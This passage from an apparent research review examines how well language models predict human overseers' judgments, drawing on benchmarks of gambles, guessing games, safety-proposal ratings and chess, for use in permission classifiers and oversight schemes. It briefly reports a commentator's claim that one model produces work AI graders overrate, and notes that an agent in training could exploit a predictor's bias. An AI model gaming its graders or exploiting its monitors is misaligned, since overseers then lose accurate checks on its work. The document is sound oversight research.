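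How researchers obtain predictions matters at least as much. When Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for post-trained models, many scores fell far below zero, which would bring SimBench into agreement with the other two studies. The advantage of large post-trained models on SimBench therefore depends on letting them write out percentages. A permission classifier that only outputs "allow" or "block" might not have this advantage. The post-trained models might also have done better on Psych-201 and the games if the researchers had asked for percentages there.

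The difference in scoring also contributes, because log-likelihood penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the SimBench score does. It can't be the whole explanation, since post-trained models also did worse than base models on accuracy in Psych-201 and on correlation in the games.

Which study is most relevant to the developer's permission prompts depends on what the model has to predict. A log of sixty decisions by one person resembles a Psych-201 transcript, so a base model is worth testing if the aim is to predict her next click. Predicting how a hundred overseers would answer a new kind of request is more like SimBench. None of these studies measured a person's judgment after an hour's reflection, and a model that leans towards what people endorse might predict that judgment better than it predicts her click.

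### When more reasoning looks more human

Reasoning models had the largest average loss on Psych-201, but one study, *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), appears to have found the opposite. *DIVERSITY WITHOUT FIDELITY* (Andric, 2026) describes it as contradicting the other results in a single setting. In the study, people and language models played a game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to pick the odd one out.

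People were right in about 61% of games, compared with 68% for the best possible strategy and 25% for guessing. The researchers described each player with a few numbers, such as how evenly the player weighed early and late evidence and how strongly the final answer depended on that evidence. They tested eight reasoning models at low and high effort, and more reasoning usually moved these numbers closer to the human values.

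This doesn't contradict the Psych-201 result. Guiomar and colleagues compared amounts of reasoning within the same models, so their result doesn't show what post-training did. The models also played the game themselves rather than predicting a person's answer. And because people play this game fairly well, a model that starts out bad at it will look more human as it improves. At low effort, for example, GPT-5's button choices barely depended on the evidence.

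With more reasoning, the models reached success rates similar to people's but made different mistakes. People lost 1.5 percentage points to poor choices of which button to press and 5.8 to poor conclusions from what they saw, while the models lost 5.1 and 2.9. Someone who used such a model to predict a human player would therefore expect the wrong kinds of mistakes.

More reasoning made little difference on SimBench, where the models did have to predict people. Hu and colleagues found that o4-mini's score rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned before answering.

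Andric tested reasoning in longer interactions. Five agents negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns, and an authority decided whatever they left unresolved. The agents reached agreement in 1 of 180 negotiations without reasoning and in none of 135 with it. The same models usually reached agreement when they kept structured notes on concessions and open issues. The study had no human players for comparison, but real negotiations of this kind reach full consensus about a third of the time.

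In a scenario about emergency power cuts, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning looked convincing turn by turn. At least one agent softened its position in 93% of the fifteen negotiations, and no two followed the same path. But all of them ended without a deal, so a tester who checked only how varied the moves were would have approved the model even though the outcome never changed.

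## Checking whether the model expects people to be too rational

A model expects people to be too rational if it predicts the correct choice more often than people make it. For simple gambles, the correct choice usually means the option with the higher expected value, or average winnings. Models from 2024 made this error when they reasoned step by step. Newer models make a wider range of errors, so a developer has to check her own model against her own records.

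### Predicting choices between gambles

The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They tested five models on 9,831 problems from a public dataset, each a choice between two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem, so we know the share of answers that favored each gamble.

The researchers asked the models to predict one person's choice, predict the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, or choose for themselves. In one version of each question, they told the model to answer without explanation, and in another, to think step by step first. The table gives the correlations for predictions of one person's choice. Claude 3 Opus answered only the step-by-step version.

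| Model | With people, direct answer | With people, step by step | With expected value, direct answer | With expected value, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's real choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. The direct answers followed expected value even less closely, but they deviated from it differently than people do. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers, and the best fit was a mixture in which the model mostly treated people as roughly rational but in a minority of cases ignored the probabilities altogether. Reasoning probably removed that mistake, which would explain why the predictions' correlation with people's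 choices rose. But it also pushed the predictions much closer to expected value than people's choices are.

Suppose 70 of 100 people choose $45 for certain over a coin flip for $100. A model that answers directly 20 times might answer "the $45" 12 times. Its predicted share is then 60%, with a squared error of (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. A model that reasons first calculates that the flip is worth $50 on average and answers "the flip" every time. It therefore predicts that nobody takes the $45, and its squared error is 0.49. If the certain amount were $55, the same calculation would favor the certain money, which most people would also take, so the test would not reveal that the model expects people to be too rational.

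Squared error got worse with reasoning for three of the four models that answered both with and without it, even though their correlation with people improved. GPT-4 Turbo's error rose from 0.137 to 0.160. The researchers averaged 15 to 33 direct answers per problem for these three models but collected only one reasoned answer, because in a trial on 1,000 problems, repeated reasoned answers to the same problem never varied. Each reasoned prediction was therefore either 0% or 100%. Asking for percentages lowered GPT-4 Turbo's squared error with reasoning to 0.120, and its correlation with expected value fell to 0.85.

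The prompts may have made the models look more rational than they otherwise would. They described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages an expected-value calculation. Both the direct and step-by-step versions included this phrase, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. But the difference might have been smaller if the prompts had named no goal.

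Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey. With step-by-step reasoning, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with expected value, compared with about 0.97 when the prompt described men and women of various ages. The monkey predictions also matched real human choices better, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with about 0.54.

### Inferring what people want from what they choose

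Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inferring preferences from choices, using a 2017 psychology experiment by Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 choices between bags of candy and ranked them by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. For example, someone who picks a single black candy over a bag of four other colors probably likes black candy a lot, but taking the only bag on offer reveals nothing about what the chooser likes.

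A rational observer can work backwards from a model of choice. If U(j) is the total utility of the candies in bag j, a standard model gives the probability of choosing that bag as

P(j) = exp(U(j)) / Σ exp(U(k)),

where the sum runs over all the bags on offer. With two bags, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of any set of utilities u after seeing the choice:

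P(u given the choice) ∝ P(the choice given u) · P(u).

The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with rankings based on this kind of calculation, so people interpret each other's choices almost as if everyone chose rationally. The models did the same when they reasoned. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.65 without reasoning and 0.97 with it. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of candy, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.87.

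People make a similar mistake about gambles. In a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, cited by Liu and colleagues, people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they were. But nobody predicted other people's choices on the problems the models saw, so we can't tell whether the models overestimated human rationality more than a human forecaster would.

People also assume that others are more rational than they are, so reading a model's predictions is a poor way to catch the error. If the model predicts that the developer will refuse to delete old_results because nobody has checked what is in it, a colleague will probably find that convincing. Only the log shows that she clicks "allow". The assumption can also distort what a model learns from the log. If it treats sixty approvals as considered choices, it may infer that she doesn't mind losing files, when she was tired.

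### Choosing rationally and expecting others to

A model can choose rationally without expecting people to, but the models in the gambling study expected people to choose about as rationally as the models themselves did. With reasoning, GPT-4o's answers correlated with expected value at 0.94 when it predicted a person's choice and at 0.93 when it chose for itself.

Many later experiments measure only what models choose. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests, and most of the models outscored the people. In one test, players bet on whether a coin was in a red box or a blue one, knowing how many of the ten boxes were each color. The models nearly always chose the more common color, while people often didn't when the split was six to four.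 People also bet cautiously at those odds and raised their bets as the odds improved, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% at any odds. These choices would make bad forecasts of a human player, but Li and colleagues didn't ask the models to predict what people would do.

Models' own choices are not always more rational than people's, either. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) ran 11 models through nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. On average, the models came closer than people to the best decision in experiments with a single decision maker. But in a forecasting experiment, four of the stronger models did better than people in a stable market and worse in an unstable one. A forecaster should ignore the latest surprise in demand in the stable market and adjust her forecast by 94% of it in the unstable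 one. People adjusted by 59% in the stable market and 89% in the unstable one, while the four models adjusted by 15% to 40% and 26% to 71%.

The 2026 study of product choices by Sun and colleagues also complicates the picture. They tested a theory in which a shopper values a product at

u = a · quality − b · price,

and the situation changes the weights a and b. A jar of jam seems like a luxury in an organic farm store, where quality matters more, and a staple in a convenience store, where price matters more. A strictly consistent shopper would ignore the setting, because the jam and its price are the same. All 12 models responded to it, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash responded more strongly than Qwen3 32B, a smaller model.

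So the newer models shared a human inconsistency, but usually not for the reason the theory gives. In most cases, the weights on price and quality did not both shift as predicted. Such a model might match a shopper's choice at today's price but not after the price goes up. Sun and colleagues based their description of human shoppers on the theory and older experiments, so they can't say how much the models differed from people answering the same questions.

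The evidence on prediction is also mixed. In Shapira and colleagues' study of games and lotteries, post-trained models usually predicted people's choices between lotteries better than their base models did. We should therefore test whether a newer model overestimates human rationality rather than assume that it does.

### Guessing games

One game shows the difference between choosing rationally and expecting others to. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning lowers the guess to 15 and eventually to 0, which is the Nash equilibrium. Most people stop after one or two steps, so a player who guesses 0 usually loses.

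In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had language models play this game. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick among them. *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, a summary from the economists' own HSE University, reports that the models expected too much logic from their opponents, whether first-year students or experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart". Larger models chose lower numbers and smaller ones stayed closer to typical human guesses, according to The Brighter Side of News' *AI models tested in a classic economics game reveal major differences*. Greater size therefore seems to have made the models play less like people in this game.

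But a model can guess too low either because it misjudges people or because it plays the game badly. Suppose people's guesses average 36, so the winning number is 24. A model that expects an average of 15 and guesses 10 has misjudged people. A model that correctly expects 36 but answers 0 because that is the textbook solution has played badly. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask each model what average it expects. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests built partly on records of people playing this game, also treats playing to win and predicting a person as separate tasks.

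Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, separated the two explanations differently, by changing the opponent. Each of 28 models played 50 times against "humans", 50 times against other AI models and 50 times against models like itself. Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AI than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI, so they could find the equilibrium but didn't predict that people would play it. The other seven included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which typically guessed 50 against everyone, and GPT-4.1 nano, which typically guessed 0.

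A guess of 20 makes sense if the model expects an average of 30, which is within Kim's usual range of human guesses, 22 to 33. These models may therefore not have overestimated how rational people are. The human opponents existed only in the prompt, so we don't know whether 20 would have won. The reasoning models in Kim's experiment still expected people to stop well short of the equilibrium when run at their maximum reasoning settings, so a model that reasons for a long time need not assume that everyone else does too.

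### Whether more reasoning helps

Letting a model reason for longer has made little difference to how well it predicts people's ordinary choices. On SimBench, longer reasoning changed the scores of o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by little more than a point, raising one and lowering the other. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes models deliberate too rationally about questions that people answer by rules of thumb. That would fit the results on gambles, but they didn't test this explanation.

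A test on real behavior gave the same result. *OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark covering three months of activity by 200 users of a short-video platform. Models had to predict from a user's history what that user did next, such as whether they liked a video, how long they watched it or what they wrote to customer service. This is much closer to predicting a developer from her log than answering a survey question is. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 30.8 with its reasoning mode on or off. Turning the mode on raised the score by 0.8 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.2 at 1.7 billion, and lowered it by 0.3 at 0.6 billion.

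Chen and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found mostly generic justifications and guesses from surface patterns. The models rarely tried to work out the user's state, for instance whether they were getting tired. They also predicted too many positive actions, such as likes. Expecting people to be too rational doesn't explain that error, since scrolling past a video is no less rational than liking it. The same tendency would make a permission classifier predict too many approvals.

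The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. The 8-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained scored 41.4 when it was taught to reason about the user's profile, recent state and likely interest in the item, but only 34.3 when it was trained on free-form reasoning. Sun and colleagues saw something similar in four Qwen3 models. Reasoning didn't make the models' choices less sensitive to the setting, but when the prompt explicitly told them to focus on enjoyment or practicality, they had to reason first to weigh price and quality as people do.

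In the business experiments, Zhang and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to explain its reasoning before each decision. This moved its answers closer to people's in five of the nine experiments, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, you would have to move one set of answers to turn it into the other. Reasoning mainly shifted the average answer, but the larger problem in many of the experiments was that the model's answers varied too little. People changed their orders after a bad day, while the model often kept ordering the same quantity. Zhang and colleagues didn't test dedicated reasoning models, which might behave differently.

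One of these experiments shows that reasoning can improve a model's average while weakening the bias a researcher wants to reproduce. People order more stock when they pay for it themselves than when customers finance it. Without reasoning, the model ordered an average of 9.2 units in the first case and 7.9 in the second. With reasoning, it ordered 10.0 and 9.5. Reasoning brought the overall level closer to people's but reduced the difference between the two cases from 1.3 units to 0.5.

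Longer interactions can hide a failure of this kind. In Andric's simulated negotiations, reasoning made one model's moves more varied but never led to a deal. Agreement was possible, since a simple program that made more concessions as the deadline approached reached a deal in 14 of 15 attempts under the same rules. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, by contrast, made a counteroffer on every turn of every negotiation.

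Neither extra room to write nor free-form private thinking helped. With structured notes, 141 of 180 negotiations ended in agreement, though some models' negotiations almost all ended in compromise, which isn't realistic either. Andric's agents played roles rather than predicting particular people, so the lesson applies mainly to testers who use a model to simulate a whole exchange with an overseer.

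All of these results concern ordinary choices. Reasoning could help more with expert judgments, because the experts reason at length too.

### Splitting the errors

A developer can test whether a model expects people to be too rational by comparing its errors when people chose correctly with its errors when they didn't. She first needs a standard for the correct choice that doesn't come from the model. This could be expected value for gambles or, for permission requests, the verdict of a reviewer who knows all the facts and hasn't seen the model's predictions.

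Suppose the developer answered 1,000 requests, and the reviewer decided she was right on 800 and wrong on 200. The table compares two models that predicted her answers.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted her correctly when she was right (800 requests) | 700 | 780 |
| Predicted her correctly when she was wrong (200 requests) | 100 | 50 |
| Predicted her correctly overall | 800 | 830 |
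| Predicted that she would answer correctly | 800 | 930 |

The new model is more accurate, but it predicted that she would be right 930 times when she was right only 800 times. The 930 in the last row is the sum of the 780 requests on which she was right, as predicted, and the 150 on which she was wrong. The old model was less accurate but didn't overestimate her overall, because it made 100 errors in each direction.

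The direction of her mistakes also matters. Suppose she allowed a dangerous request in 150 of the 200 cases and refused a harmless one in the other 50. A model that expects her to be too rational will do badly on both kinds. A model that leans towards refusal will mispredict many of the dangerous requests but do well on the harmless ones, and one that predicts too many approvals will do badly only on the harmless ones.

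She should also ask the model, in a separate session, what it would decide. If its decisions almost always match its predictions of hers, including on the requests where she was wrong, it is probably using its own judgment in place of hers. She can run the whole test with reasoning on and off to see whether reasoning makes this worse for her model.

The test needs many reviewer mistakes. With 200 mistakes, a measured accuracy of 25% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, but with 20 it is about 10 points. If the reviewer is wrong on 5% of requests, collecting 200 mistakes takes 4,000 reviewed requests. The researcher can reduce the work by having the reviewer concentrate on risky commands, as long as both models are tested on the same selection of requests.

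If the oversight scheme needs the model to predict an overseer's judgment after reflection, she must compare the predictions with that judgment. Testing them against her clicks would count some of the model's best predictions as errors.

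## Testing the model on judgments that overseers make

The most relevant tests use people's judgments of outputs, plans and actions, because a model could predict survey answers and choices between gambles well and still fail to predict an overseer's verdicts. Two gambles take seconds to read and differ only in their amounts and odds. An overseer usually has less to calculate and more to read, such as a two-page plan. Her verdict on the plan depends on whether she expects it to work, whether she thinks the goal is worth the effort, and whether she read it properly.

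TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals, is one such test. Baig and colleagues wanted to know whether models could give feedback on proposals in place of experienced researchers. Nobody can look up which proposal is better, so the benchmark uses the researchers' preferences as the standard.

### How ten researchers judged the proposals

Claude Opus 4.6 started with 93 proposals by full-time safety researchers and wrote questions that might have prompted them, such as what research would help when a defense does well in tests but fails against new attacks. Baig and colleagues settled on 45 questions, including some they wrote themselves, and Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each, 135 in all.

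Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, four to a question. They scored each one from 1, a typical idea from a language model, to 5, an idea worthy of a full-time researcher, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The process took about ten minutes per proposal, so their final scores are much closer to reflective judgments than the three-to-five-second comparisons used to train the 2017 reward model.

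Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, researchers with strong confidence agreed 68% of the time with colleagues who had not been part of their discussion, while agreement stayed near chance when confidence was weak or medium. Averaging two partners' first scores did not help, so the conversation itself seems to have improved the judgments.

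Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 of the disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. These last two kinds of disagreement can remain even when people understand each other perfectly.

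For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the set to 92 pairs.

The human agreement rate of 77% is an estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues instead took one score for each proposal from people who had not discussed it with the researcher behind the label, and checked which score was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depended on which pairs the limit removed, ranging from 70% to 82% across random removals.

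The filtering makes the labels more reliable but less typical of the judgments overseers make. After the discussions, only 18% of the comparisons within a question came from a researcher with strong confidence, and an overseer who has to rule on every proposal can't skip the rest. Even if a model matched all 92 labels, we wouldn't know how well it does on the proposals that experts are unsure about. A single researcher also supplied about 40% of the labels, so a high score would partly reflect how well a model predicts that person.

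### What the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. In the main test, each model received the scoring guide the researchers used and gave the probability that a particular researcher would prefer each of two proposals. The software averaged these probabilities over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the original question. Scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5.

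The table shows five of the models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. For the middle column, the prompt also included the researchers' scores and comments on other proposals. For the last column, the model gave its own preference instead of predicting a researcher's.

| Model | Predicting a researcher | Predicting, with examples | Giving its own preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 59% | 60% |
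| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 53% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 54% | 47% |

Claude Opus 5 matched the researchers more often when it gave its own opinion than when it tried to predict theirs. Across all 19 models, however, the average match rate was 52% in both cases.

The examples helped some models and hurt others. When Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations, they often found crude rules, such as that a particular researcher likes a particular technique. In one explanation, a model described a researcher who marks down projects that rely heavily on synthetic data. A model that reads the developer's log could make the same mistake. It might conclude that she refuses to delete any folder with "results" in its name, when she was worried about losing work that had no backup. That rule would fit her past decisions but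 fail when a folder with a different name held work that had no backup.

### What 92 pairs can show

If a model guesses on n pairs, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n),

which is 5.2 percentage points for n = 92. About 95% of guessing models would score within two standard errors of 50%, or between roughly 40% and 60%. All 19 scores lie inside that range or at its edge.

Fable 5 is at the upper edge, and Baig and colleagues describe it as narrowly above chance, but it is also the best of 19 models. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, which is almost exactly what happened. The standard deviation of the 19 scores is 5.1 points, and guessing would produce about 5.2. Real differences between the models could still exist, but chance alone could explain these scores. The true uncertainty is probably greater than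 the formula gives, because the same proposals appear in several pairs. Without the four proposals that appear ten times each, Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from 56% to 40%, while Fable 5 scores 62%.

The results show that these models fall short of the experts. Fable 5's 95% range runs from about 50% to 70%, below the estimated human rate of 77%, though that estimate is also uncertain.

These scores are very weak evidence about a trend. The nine models released before June 2026 averaged 51.6%, and the ten released later averaged 52.1%. We would expect this result if newer models were no better at the task, but a real change of several points in either direction could also have produced it. The standard error of the difference between two models is up to about 7 points, so a successor would have to score about 15 points higher or lower before the change was clear. Detecting a change of 5 points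 would take around 800 pairs, or fewer if the two models gave the same answer on most of them.

A low score from a single new model wouldn't establish a decline either. Guessing produces scores below 50% about half the time, and only a score below about 40% would be surprising.

The best evidence that any model did more than guess comes from varying how long it reasoned. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. Differences in training can't explain these gains, because both settings use the same model. No other model clearly improved in both versions of the test.

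Chance might explain the 12-point gain, though, since it amounts to only 11 pairs. Suppose the two settings gave different verdicts on 31 pairs, with the longer reasoning right on 21 of them and the shorter on 10. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and testing many models makes it more likely that at least one will show such a split. The second version used the same 92 labels, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Still, reasoning plausibly helps more here than with gambles, because the researchers also reasoned about each proposal and argued over it.

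### Errors that lean one way

A low score can come from random errors or from a consistent bias. A bias is more dangerous in an oversight scheme because an agent in training can learn to exploit it, but it is also easier to fix.

Many of the models changed their predictions when the order of the two proposals was swapped. For the most sensitive model, the predicted probability moved by 25 points on average. Suppose such a model gives proposal A a 62% chance when A comes first and 37% when A comes second. The average is 49.5%, so the model has almost no preference, but software that queries the model only once would pick whichever proposal came first. Fable 5's predictions shifted by 4 points on average, about as much as they varied when it answered the same prompt twice. Models with larger shifts tended to score lower on the benchmark (r = −0.46), even though the benchmark averages over both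 orders.

The models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted the proposals. They had the same scoring guide as the researchers, with an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the explanations from five leading models relied mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions.

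Showing the models the question probably made them less accurate. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, the 19 models scored 33% on average when the prompt included the question and 47% when it didn't. Since 47% is still about chance, hiding the question seems to have removed an error without giving the models any skill at the task. Other researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of these pairs, so the labels were not especially noisy. But with only 18 pairs, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

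A permission predictor could have the same bias. The developer might ask an agent to "free up disk space", and the agent might propose either deleting old_results, which clears 90 gigabytes, or deleting temporary files, which clears 30. The first plan answers her request more fully, but she may well prefer the second. A model that judges plans by how well they carry out her words would then predict the wrong choice, and it would make this error most often when a plan follows the instructions too literally.

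In another test, Baig and colleagues had five models compare the proposals on one quality at a time. The models' ratings of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. But the models' predictions of those preferences hardly reflected their novelty ratings (−0.22 to 0.12). The predictions mostly followed their ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), which were only weakly related to what the researchers preferred (0.07 to 0.23).

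So the models could assess something that mattered to the experts, but gave it a different weight than the experts did. This is more hopeful than if the models hadn't understood the proposals, because a developer could ask the model to rate several qualities separately, then use past judgments to estimate how much weight her overseers give to each. She would need to check the result on new pairs, since a pattern found by searching 92 pairs may not hold in others.

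### Better at research than at predicting researchers

Models have improved quickly at the work these experts do. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them on eight open-ended AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

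Most of the TASTE models came out during the same period, and the newer ones showed no visible gain in predicting which proposals researchers would prefer. This doesn't establish that fidelity stayed flat while research ability rose, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and TASTE could easily miss a modest improvement. But a developer can't infer one ability from the other, because TasteVal scores predictions against how experiments turn out, while TASTE scores them against experts' preferences, so a model that correctly sees a flaw the expert missed loses the point.

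Experts sometimes misjudge ideas. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) describes earlier research in which expert reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. A model with a low score on TASTE may therefore still have good judgment about research, but it is a poor substitute for asking the researcher, which is what matters if the oversight scheme depends on her judgment.

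A test can easily leave out the human overseer, as Kanke's own experiment did. Six models read recent papers, proposed 415 small experiments, and ranked them before another agent ran them. Three language models then judged the experiments' value. The proposing models' top choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks would, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than whichever experiment the model had written first. Good agreement with the judges would show that models share a standard, but human overseers might not accept it. One study Kanke cites found that language models are strongly biased toward approval when they judge whether a research proposal is sound.

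Another possible standard is what a community goes on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did far worse on the concrete approaches. Unlike ratings, publications record real choices, but they also depend on funding, deadlines and which experiments happened to work. Proposing research is also a different task from predicting a reviewer's verdict.

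Some users have also complained about the newest models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. This is a commentator's impression, and a model may understand what a user wants without acting on it. But if the impression is right, using another AI model to check Astra's work would be risky, because the checker might approve work that the user would reject.

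### Everyday preferences

Overseers more often compare two answers to a question than two research proposals. These comparisons are the usual data for reward models, and researchers have many more of them. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs from public forums. In this study, a "more capable" model is one that is larger, trained on more preference data, or both. The results fell into three groups.

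Performance on adversarial tests, which check whether a model can detect deceptive features in an answer, rose steadily with model size and data. Performance on objective tests, which have well-defined answers, improved only in the larger models. Performance on subjective tests, which use the preferences of a limited number of people or AI systems, showed no trend with scale.

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new reward model on 1,000 comparisons. In 600 of them, one answer is factually wrong and the judges prefer the correct one. In the other 400, both answers are correct and the judges choose by taste. The old model gets 70% of the factual comparisons right and the new one gets 85%, while both get 65% of the taste comparisons right. Overall accuracy rises from 68% to 77%. The new model has only become better at finding the right answer, but the developer might conclude from the overall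 accuracy that it understands her judges better.

A larger model should be better at predicting an overseer's judgment whenever that judgment follows the facts and she knows them. For example, whether a script deletes files that another program still uses is a factual matter, and a careful overseer would want a predictor that detects such deletions. The gain is less certain when she has to weigh the benefit of a tidy disk against the small chance of needing an old file, because two sensible people could look at the same facts and decide differently.

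Results on subjective tests may be flat because larger models learn the tastes of forum users more precisely, which doesn't help if the judges in the test have other tastes. The judges may also be too inconsistent for any model to predict much better. Some of the preferences came from AI systems, so the lack of a trend doesn't only reflect human judgments. TASTE is also a subjective test, with labels from a few people, but it is too small to confirm the pattern.

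Training on the forum data first did help when the researchers then trained the models on particular sets of human preferences, with 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. It generally improved the results, by more than 5% on many of the subtasks. This suggests that a model can learn from a broad public first and adapt to particular judges later. But even the smallest of these sets is more than a hundred times as large as one developer's log of sixty decisions.

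## Training a stronger model on its overseers' choices

Developers trained most of the models in the earlier comparisons to continue text or to give good answers, not to predict particular people. The models' poor predictions might come from that training rather than from their capability. If so, training a capable model directly on people's choices should remove many of the errors. Chess is a good test of this, because computers play far better than any person and websites have recorded hundreds of millions of human games along with the players' ratings.

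### Chess engines and Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) measured how often chess programs picked the move a person had played. The test used about 500,000 positions from games on the website Lichess for each of nine groups of players, rated from 1100 to 1900. Stockfish, an engine that searches through possible continuations, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%.

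Playing better didn't make these engines worse predictors. An early, weak version of Leela matched 26% of human moves at best, while the strongest version tested reached 46%. For players of almost every rating, the strongest versions of Stockfish also predicted moves better than versions the researchers had weakened by limiting their search. People often play the best move, especially when it is the only good one, so an engine that finds the best move will often predict theirs correctly.

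The researchers then trained Leela's network design on human games instead. They made nine networks, together called Maia, each trained on 12 million games by players in one rating group. That many games is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play. Maia matched 46% to 53% of human moves, and each network best predicted players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia also predicted people's serious mistakes better than Leela did.

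Part of Maia's lead may come from not looking ahead. When Maia searched through continuations before predicting a move, its match rate fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, about the size of its lead over the best version of Leela.

Later models have improved on Maia. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several of them on 884,049 positions from fast games.

| Model | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
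|---|---|---|
| Maia (network closest to the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Within the Maia-3 family, larger models predicted people better. Monroe and colleagues also trained the same design on games that Leela played against itself. The resulting network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and versions of Leela that used it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. So the same design can produce either a better player or a better predictor of players, depending on its training games.

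A score of 57.1% may be closer to the maximum than it looks. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the same amateur won't always make the same move in the same position.

### Knowing the best move and predicting a worse one

Maia-2 takes a player's rating as an input, so one network can predict both beginners' and experts' moves. When the rating is low, it might predict a blunder because it no longer represents the threat on the board. Or it might still represent the threat and predict that the beginner will miss it. Only the second case would show that a model can overcome the curse of knowledge, meaning that it can represent a threat without predicting that the player will respond to it.

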